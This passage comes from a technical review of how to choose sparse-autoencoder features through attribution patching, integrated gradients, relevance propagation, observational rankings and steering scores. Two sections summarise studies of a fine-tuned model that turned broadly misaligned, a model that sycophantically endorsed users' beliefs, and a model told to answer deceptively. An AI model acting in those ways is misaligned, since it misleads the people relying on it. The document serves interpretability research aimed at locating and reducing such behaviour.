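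An easily overlooked bug can make every feature's gradient zero. Marks and colleagues insert the SAE into the model and add the error term back. If the program computes that term as x − x̂, the reconstruction x̂ is both added and subtracted, so any change to a feature cancels out. They avoid this by treating the error term as a constant.

An inactive feature with a slope of 3 would top many gradient rankings, but its attribution under zero ablation is 0 because there is no activation to remove. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe the gradient as suited to finding features that could cause a completion, and attribution as suited to finding features that did cause it. Because attribution is used to find actual causes, they suggest computing it on the model's own completions rather than text from another source.

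When prompts vary, the investigator should multiply activation by slope on each prompt first, then average the results. Suppose a feature fires on one prompt in ten, with an activation of 10 and a slope of 0.5, and has a slope of 0 on the others. Its average attribution is −0.5, but computing it from the average activation of 1 and the average slope of 0.05 would give only −0.05. Guo and colleagues show that this gap is a covariance between activation and slope, and that it can be larger than the product of the averages for features that rarely fire.

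### An example with three features

Suppose three features contribute separately to a metric. Features A and B contribute linearly. A has an activation of 8 and a slope of 0.05, and B has an activation of 1.5 and a slope of 1.2. Feature C has an activation of 6 and contributes 3 tanh(a/2) when its activation is a. This contribution rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 3.

| Feature | Activation | Slope | Attribution | Exact zero-ablation effect |
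|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.05 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.80 | −1.80 |
| C | 6 | 0.015 | −0.09 | −2.99 |

Ranking by activation gives A, C, B. Attribution gives B, A, C, and exact ablation gives C, B, A. The attribution estimates for A and B are exact because their effects are linear. Attribution ranks C last even though C has the largest effect.

C's contribution is saturated at an activation of 6. The curve is nearly flat there, so a small decrease in activation would hardly change the metric, and the gradient is close to zero. Ablation reduces the activation to zero, passing through the steep part of the curve, which the gradient at 6 doesn't reflect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn of the same problem with gradients on the plateau of a sigmoid, which is also an S-shaped curve.

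Other measures would change the order again. Dividing each exact effect by the activation gives 0.05 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.50 for C, so B comes first. If C's average activation were 5, mean ablation would change the metric by only 0.03, because C contributes almost as much at 5 as at 6.

### How good the estimates are for SAE features

Published tests suggest that cases like C are not typical of SAE features, at least in the middle and later layers. In Zhang and Wang's test on GPT-2 Small, attribution had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact patching effects. This figure may overstate the agreement, because most of the effects were tiny and a few large ones probably dominate the correlation. The test also covered only one task, identifying who received something in a sentence.

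Guo and colleagues tested a wider range of models and tasks, ablating single features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as recalling capital cities and simple arithmetic. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases. They also pushed the state along decoder directions by increasing amounts. When the push matched a feature's maximum activation, the predicted direction of the effect was still right for nearly all features. At five times that size, the prediction was off by more than half for most features. Ablation never moves a feature further than its own activation, so it mostly stays in the range where the estimate works.

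Marks and colleagues found that attribution was generally accurate for the features and error terms of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. But it underestimated the true effects in the first layer's MLP (the block of neurons in a layer) and in the residual stream in early layers, possibly because a change in an early layer passes through more nonlinear steps before it reaches the output.

The estimates are much worse for larger components. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution with exact patching for whole MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large and found a correlation of 0.006, which is no better than guessing. This may be partly because replacing an entire MLP output changes the state much more than removing one feature does. The estimates for SAE features may not be equally accurate in every model and layer.

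### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients corrects for saturation by averaging the slope along the path from the current activation to its replacement. For C, which goes from 6 to 0, the slope is 0.065 at an activation of 4.5 and 0.895 at 1.5, averaging 0.48. Multiplying this by the change in activation, −6, gives an estimate of −2.88, close to the exact −2.99. Two points are enough here because one of them falls on the steep part of the curve.

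Marks and colleagues average over ten points and report significantly better estimates for the early components that attribution had underestimated. All the features at one layer can share these backward passes, so the method takes about ten times as much compute as attribution for that layer, regardless of the number of features. Sharing the passes requires moving all the features along the path together, so the slope for one feature also reflects changes in the others. Features at different layers need separate passes, because changing an early feature alters the later ones. Marks and colleagues say this was feasible because their models were small.

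Giving each component its own path avoids the mixing but takes far more compute. Zhang and Wang estimate that it takes about 25 GPU-days per task for the attention heads of a model with 8 billion parameters.

### Relevance propagation

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues still use a single backward pass, but they replace gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. At each nonlinear step, the backward pass treats part of the calculation as a constant, such as the attention weights or the number by which a normalisation layer divides the state.

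For an activation function, this means using the ratio of output to input in place of the local slope. For feature C, the ratio is 2.99 divided by 6, or about 0.5. Multiplying it by the change in activation gives −2.99, which matches the true effect exactly because C is the function's only input and the replacement value is zero. In a real network, many features feed into each nonlinear step, so the result is only an approximation.

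Relevance propagation often approximates exact patching well. In the GPT-2 Large test where attribution had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, relevance propagation reached 0.956. It also did better than attribution in a range of other models with up to 7 billion parameters, mainly for MLP outputs and the residual stream. These tests used whole components on one task. The evidence for SAE features comes from Pythia-70M, where the feature groups it selected explained the model's choice of verb about as well as those chosen with integrated gradients, with less computation. The main drawback is having to choose a suitable rule for each type of layer.

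### Second-order terms

A straight line is only the first term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang add the next one, which takes account of curvature:

m(r) − m(f) ≈ (r − f) m′(f) + ½ (r − f)² m″(f)

The extra term requires a second backward pass for each component, so it takes more compute than plain attribution when there are many candidates. It has to use the curvature of the whole network after the edit. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of the component's own activation function, the corrected estimates were worse than the uncorrected ones.

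In GPT-2 Small, the full correction reduced the average error for SAE features by 81–86%, although that error was already small. A clearer example is one attention head whose exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest among 144 heads. Attribution estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The second-order estimate of 0.404 moved it up to 12th.

The correction doesn't help much with feature C because the curvature at an activation of 6 is also small. The estimate only moves from −0.09 to −0.35, and C is still last. In one of Zhang and Wang's tests, on Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error, from 22% to 47%. They address this by dividing the path into several steps and correcting at each one. With five steps, the estimate for C becomes −2.93. Across nine tasks on smaller models, the multi-step method was about as accurate as integrated gradients with the same amount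 of compute, and more accurate on two of the tasks.

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to flag estimates that may be wrong. They divide its size by the size of the attribution and flag ratios above roughly 0.3. For C the ratio is about 3, so an investigator would know to check it despite its low rank. On Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much. The test could also fail on a curve that is completely flat at the current activation, where the slope and curvature are both zero, so Zhang and Wang also flag any component with an attribution of exactly zero.

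### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two causes of missed components and corrected for both in a method called AtP*. One is attention saturation. A head divides its attention among tokens using a softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1. When nearly all the attention is on one token, small changes in the scores barely change the shares, so the gradient is close to zero even if a larger change would move the head's attention entirely. AtP* recalculates the shares exactly and uses gradients only for what comes after them. This correction applies to the queries and keys from which a head computes its scores. Saturation in later heads can also affect the estimate for a feature in the residual stream, but the correction does not directly cover that case.

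The other cause, cancellation, also applies to features. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

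To reduce this risk, AtP* runs the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves the direct effect visible. The extra passes take modest compute compared with exact ablation, but many times that of plain attribution.

### Combining estimates with exact measurements

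Attribution can serve as a filter before exact measurement. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the size of their attribution, then measure the exact effects from the top down. If an investigator does this with the top 200 features from a dictionary of a million, the check takes 200 runs per prompt and removes every feature whose estimate was too high.

This won't find a feature like C, whose estimate was too low to reach the top 200. A shortlist from a label search has the same problem, but here there is a way to test for missed features. Kramár and colleagues set aside the components with large estimates, patch random groups of the remaining ones and use the results to put a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be. If patching the groups has little effect, they probably contain no important feature, though opposite effects within a group can cancel.

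Exact measurements of some components can also correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that attribution's errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. They measure a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for all the components they haven't measured. They use the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using all the measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

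Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate makes them more accurate on average, but it helps less with finding the most important features. The estimates' signed order stays the same, so C would still be behind A and B.

A second version of the method learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts of the same task, which can change how the components rank. For attention heads, it reduced the error in average effects on a factual task by 75–79%. Zhang and colleagues project that the method will save as much computation as the initial measurements require within a few thousand prompts. An investigator with 50 prompts would do better to use the same runs to check more features directly.

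## Why strong activation or correlation does not reveal a strong effect

Attribution needs a differentiable metric and a backward pass through the model, and many searches have neither. In those searches, the investigator records activations on a set of texts and ranks features by how strongly they fire, how much their activations differ between two conditions, or how well they predict the behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this evidence observational because collecting it doesn't change anything inside the model.

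Rankings based on observational measures, such as activation strength or correlation, often predict features' measured effects poorly, although some do much better than others. A feature's effect depends on how later layers respond to it, which is hard to infer from activations alone.

### Three ways to rank features by their activations

The simplest rule is to choose the features that fire most strongly on the prompts. To compare features fairly, this rule must account for the length of each decoder direction, since a small activation with a long direction can add as much to the state as a large activation with a short one. Templeton and colleagues therefore define a feature's activation as its raw activation multiplied by this length. The resulting ranking still measures only how far each feature moves the state, not its effect. In the earlier example with three features, the one with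 the highest activation had the smallest effect because its slope was only 0.05.

In their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that few of the most active features were among those with the largest ablation effects. They also remarked that the largest activations have the most impact, but they were comparing strong and weak activations of the same feature. Their remark doesn't imply that the most active feature on a prompt matters more than the tenth most active.

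The next rule compares a feature's average activation on texts that show the behaviour with its average on texts that don't. This removes features that are equally active on both, but keeps features that merely accompany the behaviour. Suppose a model tends to switch to Chinese when a prompt mentions a Chinese city. The average activation of a feature for city names will differ strongly between prompts that trigger the switch and prompts that don't, but ablating the feature may not stop the switching.

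The last rule ranks features by how well they predict the metric, often with a linear probe. The probe is a regression of the metric on the feature's score, which is how far the state points along the feature's decoder direction. If the probe's coefficient is 0.5, the metric is on average 0.5 higher on prompts where the score is one unit higher, but raising the score by one unit would not necessarily raise the metric by 0.5. Correlations and differences in class means have the same weakness because, for a given feature and target, they are rescaled versions of the same coefficient.

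### Activation differences in two misaligned models

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared activation differences with attribution in two case studies. The first used a model that was fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned on other subjects too. Some prompts produced both aligned and misaligned answers, so they could collect 35 pairs, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. For each feature, they subtracted the attribution for the aligned answer from the attribution for the misaligned one, averaged the differences over the pairs, and kept the 100 features with the largest averages.

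For comparison, the researchers took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned model. They then steered with the features in both sets, either suppressing a feature in the misaligned model or amplifying it in the aligned one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. More features in the attribution set changed the amount of misalignment, and the average change was larger.

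The second case study had the same result, using 148 pairs of answers and a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first by attribution difference in both studies, and it was also the strongest feature in either set for steering the aligned model towards each behaviour.

This is good evidence for using attribution to choose which features to test, but the comparison changed the data as well as the method. The attribution differences came from paired answers by one model, while the activation differences came from two models. Fine-tuning can change many features unrelated to misalignment, and for this reason Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse after broader fine-tuning. Some of attribution's advantage may therefore come from its better-matched data.

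The paired design also shows a difference that activations don't capture. Attribution is computed at the prompt tokens, which are the same for both answers in a pair, so every feature has the same activation in both cases and only the gradients differ. Comparing the answers by activation would require using the answer tokens instead.

### What the data leave undetermined

Guo and colleagues prove that activations and outputs do not, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose two prompts produce the states (x₁, x₂) = (0, 0) and (1, 0), with metric values 0 and 1. The metric could be x₁, x₁ + 5x₂ or x₁ − 100x₂, because x₂ is zero on both prompts. Every correlation and probe coefficient is the same under all three formulas, but adding one unit to x₂ would change the metric by 0, 5 or −100, respectively.

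In the general case, let x be the state at all tokens of a prompt, F(x) the metric that the rest of the model produces from it, and Δ(x) the edit. The attribution of the edit is its first-order effect, averaged over prompts:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(x) · ∇F(x)]

Let V be the space spanned by the differences between observed states. Choose a vector ζ perpendicular to V and an observed state x₁, and define another possible metric

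F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

The added term is zero at every observed state, so F and F_ζ fit the data equally well. But the attribution under F_ζ is

α(Δ) + ū · ζ

where ū is the average edit. If any part of ū lies outside V, a suitable ζ can give the attribution any value, positive or negative. The exact effect of the edit shifts by the same amount. The observations therefore cannot settle even the direction of the effect.

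The condition is easy to meet with few prompts. Guo and colleagues' evaluation groups have at most 11 prompts each, so V has at most ten dimensions, while the state of a single token in their models has between 768 and 4,096. In the median case, more than 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside V. The argument would not apply to a set of prompts large and varied enough to span the whole space. The result also treats F as unknown, but anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient and determine which function is correct.

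### Why a probe's prediction can be wrong

More prompts don't necessarily fix the problem, because a probe can be wrong for other reasons. Let ρ(Δ) be the change that a probe predicts, which is its coefficient times the average change that the edit makes to the feature's score. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between this prediction and the attribution is exactly

ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = s + c − e

The term s, the Stein residual, comes from curvature. It compares the slope of the line fitted across prompts with the average slope of the metric at each prompt. Suppose the state is a single number, equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the metric is its cube. The line through the two points has a slope of 1, so the probe predicts a change of 1 per unit, but the attribution is 3 because the curve has a slope of 3 at both points.

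The omitted-variable term, c, arises when other parts of the state vary with the feature. Suppose a state has two coordinates that are always equal in the data, and the metric is the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate fits the data perfectly and predicts that adding 1 to that coordinate will raise the metric by 1. The true effect is 0, because the edit leaves the second coordinate unchanged. More data from the same source would not reveal the mistake. Something similar could happen in an SAE when two features represent parts of one concept and nearly always fire together, but later layers use only one of them.

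The remaining term, e, is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. It is zero for steering with a fixed push, but usually not for ablation, which makes a larger edit on prompts where the feature is more active. In Guo and colleagues' example, the state x is 0 or 2 with equal probability and the metric is x²/4. For ablation, the probe predicts an average change of −½, while the attribution is −1. The probe is right here, since ablation lowers the metric from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and leaves it unchanged on the others. The equation gives only the gap between the probe's prediction and the first-order effect, which can itself be wrong when the metric is strongly curved.

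### Probe predictions and measured effects

Guo and colleagues then measured the gap in the four models from their ablation tests, using one SAE at one layer of each. The eleven tasks also included recalling people's birthplaces and giving antonyms. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. The metric was the log-probability of the correct answer. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because a probe fitted to a whole task would mostly pick up differences between answers.

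The features were chosen with FDFI, an observational method that scores each feature's importance for predicting the metric and accounts for features that vary together. It selected 756 feature-task pairs with enough data to evaluate. For a small push along the decoder direction, the median attribution was 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model, so the probe typically overstated the effect by a factor of more than 20.

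Some of this gap is probably noise, since each estimate relied on small groups of prompts. When Guo and colleagues ran simulations in which the true coefficients equalled the attributions, noise alone gave median ratios of about 7% to 23%. The observed ratios were lower than those in all 20,000 simulations, so noise doesn't explain the whole gap, but the factor of 20 isn't a precise estimate of the probe's bias.

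They also steered with the ten features per task that had the largest probe coefficients. The attribution had the right sign in all 380 cases and almost exactly the right size, while the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. But the steering changes were tiny, shifting the answer's probability by less than 0.1% in the median case, and close agreement with the gradient is expected at that scale.

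Ablation is a harder test because it removes the feature's whole contribution. The gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of ablations, but the probe did so in only 17–35% of the same ablations. The probe's figure looks worse than guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Their probe used only the prompt's final token, where many of the features never fire, so it predicted no change for those features.

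Ignoring most of the prompt was only part of the problem. Averaging the score over all tokens nearly eliminated these zero predictions, but the attributions were still typically only 10% to 30% of what the averaged score implied. The predicted direction was also still wrong in 16% to 54% of cases, judged by the sign of the attribution.

The two features in the "Turkish" example from the previous section are among the 39 that FDFI selected for naming a country's language. The feature that barely changed the answer ranked first, while the one with the larger effect ranked 23rd. The 23rd feature raised the probability of "Arabic" by only 0.014 on a prompt about Lebanon and that of "Italian" by 0.007 on one about Italy. Guo and colleagues chose this case afterwards using a rule that required attribution to do better, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

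### Which ranking finds the largest effects

An investigator who only wants a ranking may not mind if a probe's predictions are 20 times too large, as long as the order is right. To check the order, Guo and colleagues identified the FDFI-selected feature with the largest steering effect per unit of push in each of 28 combinations of model and task. They then counted how often each score ranked that feature first. Random choice would pick it in about 3 of the 28.

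| Size of the push | Attribution | FDFI score | Probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation of the feature's score | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 × maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 × maximum activation | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 × maximum activation | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The observational scores did about as well as chance throughout. Attribution was perfect for small pushes but got worse as they grew, and it did little better than chance at five times the maximum activation, where most of its estimates were off by more than half. A gradient ranking is therefore much more useful for finding what the model is doing now than for predicting the results of very strong steering.

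Guo and colleagues also chose sets of up to ten features per task and ablated each set on prompts they had not used for attribution. In all 28 combinations, the sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficient. The features with the largest probe coefficients had almost no effect on average, probably because many of them rarely fired on the new prompts.

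Other observational rules came closer to attribution. Attribution beat the difference in class means in 24 of the 28 combinations and beat FDFI in 23. On Gemma-2-2B, the FDFI sets had a larger average effect than the attribution sets. Across all the models, attribution's advantage over FDFI varied too much between tasks to rule out chance. FDFI was poor at picking the most important feature from its own shortlist, but the shortlist was often reasonable.

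### Features that point in the right direction

An observational search can also start by training a probe to detect a concept, then looking for features whose decoder directions are close to the probe's. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively. Their probe separated true from false statements very well, and removing its direction from the model's state changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the model was using that direction.

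They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE at layer 20 by alignment with the probe and, separately, by the size of the gradient of the "True"–"False" logit difference. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one. Ablating the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed 6.1% of answers, compared with 0.8% for random features. Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 12.1% of answers, even though it altered the state less than half as much as ablating the 16 most aligned with the probe.

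The 16 features with the largest gradients did no better than the probe-aligned ones, changing 5.4% of answers. This is consistent with the results for attribution, because Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by gradient without multiplying by activation, so inactive features could rank highly. Inactive features could also rank highly by probe alignment, which depends only on the decoder direction.

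Tiwari and colleagues found the most effective set of features without using gradients. They trained a sparse mask to reproduce the probe's output from a few features, using both the features' activations and their alignment with the probe. Ablating 16 of these features changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole probe direction. An observational rule can therefore work well when it uses activations and starts from a direction the model depends on, but investigators need an intervention to know that the model depends on that direction. This result also comes from only one task, with one SAE at one layer.

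On 800 statements, ablating the features shared by both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These features seem to have made the model more likely to answer "True" whether or not that was correct, so changing an answer did not necessarily make it more honest.

A feature can even point in the right direction and never fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows this in a toy model that compresses 32 artificial properties into eight dimensions and keeps 22 of them. Because the true direction of each property is known, Bal could match it to the closest decoder direction in an SAE. A match counted as successful if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90, where 1 means the directions are identical.

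In a well-trained SAE, all 22 properties had a match, but two of the matching features, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never fired when their property was present. In both cases, the toy model had stored two properties in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned one feature for the line. Activations can't be negative, so the feature fired for only one of the two properties. Ablating it had no effect on the other property, but steering in the reverse direction raised that property strongly, so a feature with no ablation effect can still be useful for steering.

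In Bal's original run, 17 of the 22 best matches in a deliberately poor SAE never fired. This 77% is a share of all 22 pairs, many of which did not pass the similarity threshold, although the abstract presents it as a share of the features that passed. In a more controlled rerun, 3 of the 18 matches above the threshold never fired. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small with a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven passed, and one of those never fired, so there is little evidence yet about how common the problem is in real models.

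### When observational rankings are useful

Some investigators have no gradient to use. Their software may record activations but not support a backward pass, or the behaviour may be one that only a judge can grade, from a finished answer. Sampling tokens isn't differentiable, so that grade has no gradient with respect to the features. Testing every active feature is also impractical if each test requires generating and grading many answers.

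Activation differences can narrow the dictionary to a manageable list of features. In their earlier work, Dupre la Tour and Mossing's team ran resource-intensive steering tests only on the features whose activations differed most. As with a label search, it is better to include too many features in the list than too few.

An investigator can sometimes use gradients even when the behaviour has to be judged. They can sort sampled answers into good and bad ones and use the log-loss of each as a differentiable metric, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did in their two case studies. If the prompts and answers are short, they can also use exact ablation, which needs no gradients.

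## Choosing features to steer a model

Ablation and attribution rank features by what they contribute to the model's current behaviour. Choosing a feature to amplify in order to change that behaviour requires a different ranking, because steering can activate an inactive feature, while ablation only affects features that are already active. Label scores don't provide this ranking either.

A more useful test is to amplify each candidate once on a neutral prompt and see how the next-token probabilities change. This filters out many features that steer badly. It is less clear how close steering with the remaining features comes to other ways of controlling a model, partly because the published comparisons cover different concepts.

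### Why removal and amplification give different rankings

The table compares setting each feature to zero with adding 6 to its activation. It includes the three features from the earlier attribution example and a new feature D, which is inactive but would raise the metric by 0.5 per unit of activation.

| Feature | Activation | Effect of ablation | Effect of adding 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −0.40 | +0.30 |
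| B | 1.5 | −1.80 | +7.20 |
| C | 6 | −2.99 | +0.01 |
| D | 0 | 0 | +3.00 |

C has the largest ablation effect but the smallest steering effect, because its contribution has already levelled off. D has no ablation effect but is the second-best feature to amplify.

Nearly all of a sparse autoencoder's features are inactive on any one prompt. For example, if an investigator wants a model to answer English questions in French, the feature that would do this may be inactive on every English prompt. Ablating features on those prompts would then never find it, because ablating an inactive feature changes nothing.

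The plain gradient gives inactive features a score, but Guo and colleagues found that gradient rankings are unreliable for very strong pushes. For strong steering, it is safer to apply the push and check the result.

### The input score and the output score

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate features that mainly detect something in the input from features that mainly push the output towards particular words. They score each feature on both roles using its top 20 logit lens tokens, written ℓ. Neither score needs a label from a person or a language model.

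For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and find the token in each where it is most active. These tokens form the set T, and the score is the share of them that also appear in ℓ:

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

A feature that fires on "primary" and also promotes "primary" gets a high input score.

The output score takes one amplified run:

1. Give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and record a_max, the activation of the most active feature at the chosen layer.
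2. Add 10 × a_max to the activation of the feature being tested, and let the rest of the model run.
3. Find the token in ℓ that ranks highest in the model's prediction, and call it ℓ*.

With r for the rank of ℓ*, p for its probability and |V| for the size of the vocabulary, the score is

P = (1 − r(ℓ*) / |V|) · p(ℓ*)

S_out = P_amplified − P_original

The rank barely affects the output score for likely tokens. In a vocabulary of 250,000, for example, the probability of a token ranked tenth is multiplied by 0.99996. An output score of 0.8 therefore means that amplifying the feature gives one of its logit lens tokens a probability of about 80%. Those tokens are normally very unlikely after a neutral prompt, so P_original is close to zero and the investigator can skip the unamplified run.

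Arad and colleagues report an average of 6 seconds per feature on one A40 graphics card. At that speed, a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 27 hours and a dictionary of a million about 70 days. For the largest dictionaries, an investigator would need to shortlist features first or use a faster implementation.

The score can miss useful features. A feature that makes the model more formal may not make any of its 20 logit lens tokens more likely, and then its score will be near zero. The score also doesn't mean much for the many features whose logit lens tokens don't form a coherent list. And a single short prompt can't show whether a feature has the same effect in other contexts.

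### How the scores vary with depth

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, or 6,800 in all. In the first half of each model, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. Features in the layers between tend to score low on both, which may mean that they pass information between other features.

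One feature at layer 8 of the smaller model fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model continue "She saw a" with a fairly fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at a higher strength the model wrote only "hair".

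Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. Those that do often steer the model towards words that accompany their top logit lens token rather than the token itself. For example, one feature's top token is "contact", but amplifying it made the model repeat "lenses". Arad and colleagues suggest that such features may be worse for steering than their output scores imply.

To test whether the output score predicts steering, the researchers continued 50 sentence openings with each feature amplified and counted how many of the feature's logit lens tokens appeared in each 20-token continuation. The average across all features was 0.5 to 0.6 tokens. Dropping features with output scores below 0.01, about 60% of the total, raised the average by about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average reached 1.1 to 1.4. Random subsets of the same sizes did no better than the full set.

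Some of this gain comes from choosing later layers, where features averaged about 0.8 without any filter. But the strictest threshold raised that average to between 1.1 and 1.4, so the score also helps to choose among late features.

This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same 20 tokens. A feature could score well on both by making the model insert "hair" into sentences where it makes no sense.

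### AxBench before and after filtering

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a more independent test. A judge model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (C), whether it is relevant to the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The harmonic mean of the three ratings is zero if any of them is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.2 give only 0.5, so a feature that makes the model mention the concept often still scores low if the text is gibberish.

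AxBench found that SAE features did much worse than simple alternatives. Arad and colleagues reran the SAE test on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, using AxBench's 1,000 concept-feature pairs from layers 20 and 31. For each pair, they used five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others to score it. The table combines their results with AxBench's published figures.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
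|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE, no filter, rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, AxBench's original figure | 0.191 | 0.140 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights for each concept, while LoReFT and ReFT-r1 learn an edit to the model's internal state. All three need training examples of the concept. With prompting, an instruction to include the concept comes before the user's request.

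The nearly threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report compares their filtered result with AxBench's original figure. Their rerun scored higher than that figure even without filtering. Filtering itself raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20, where the total improvement was 2.9-fold, and by a factor of only 1.2 at layer 31, where the total was 3.4-fold. Arad and colleagues think the rest may come from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the judging. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while AxBench used a version of GPT-4o.

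The filtered average also covers fewer concepts than the other methods' averages. If a concept's feature scored below the threshold, Arad and colleagues dropped the concept from the SAE average, but the published averages for prompting and LoRA still include it. They don't report how many concepts remained, which could make a large difference to the comparison. If 150 of the 500 did, and we counted the rest as zero, the SAE average would fall from 0.546 to 0.164. The actual average over all 500 would be higher than that, because the rejected features didn't all score zero.

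A fairer comparison would score prompting and LoRA only on the concepts that passed the filter. If those concepts are easier for every method, the gap would be wider than the table shows. This test can't measure how often another feature could replace a rejected one, because AxBench pairs each concept with a single feature.

Even at face value, the filtered SAE scores are about half of prompting's at layer 20 and less than half at layer 31. Arad and colleagues write that the filtered features reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602. Compared with ReFT-r1, it would be 87%.

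These results are good evidence for using the output score to reject features before spending time on them, but weaker evidence that SAE steering matches methods trained on examples.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

If features with clear meanings also steered better, an investigator could skip these tests and rely on label scores. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs to see whether they do. They used five SAE designs at six levels of sparsity for each of three models: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE has 16,384 features at one middle layer, with about 50 to 820 of them active per token.

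Wang and colleagues measured interpretability with a detection score. A judge model labels a feature from 15 passages that activate it, then uses the label to classify 14 new passages, and the score is the share it classifies correctly. Ten of the 14 passages are random, so a judge that always answered "none" would score about 71%. For the steering score, they followed AxBench's procedure with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They averaged both scores over 100 random features from each SAE.

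They then compared the two rankings of SAEs using Kendall's tau. For every pair of SAEs, this checks whether the more interpretable one also steers better. Ignoring ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The 90 SAEs form 4,005 pairs, and tau was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). The more interpretable SAE in a pair was therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

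The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs. Tau was 0.54 with about 50 active features per token, 0.35 with 80, and 0.18 with 160 or 320. At 520 and 820 it was slightly negative, but not reliably different from zero. Most public SAEs are at the sparse end, so the higher values are probably more relevant to them.

### What a weak positive correlation justifies

Someone who has to choose between two SAEs and can't test steering with either has some reason to choose the more interpretable one, but can expect that choice to be wrong about a third of the time.

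The correlation doesn't show that making an SAE more interpretable would make it steer better, because something else, such as sparsity, could improve both. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average tau fell to 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero.

It also doesn't justify choosing individual features by their label scores, since each data point is an average over a whole SAE. Wang and colleagues tested this separately by steering with only the most interpretable 10% of the evaluated features. The average steering score was 35% lower than with all the features on Gemma-2-2B and 19% lower on Gemma-2-9B, but 10% higher on Qwen-2.5-3B.

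A high label score is no reason to avoid a feature either, because the highly interpretable features in the same study included both strong and weak ones for steering. The label score is a poor predictor of how well a feature steers.

### The change in token confidence

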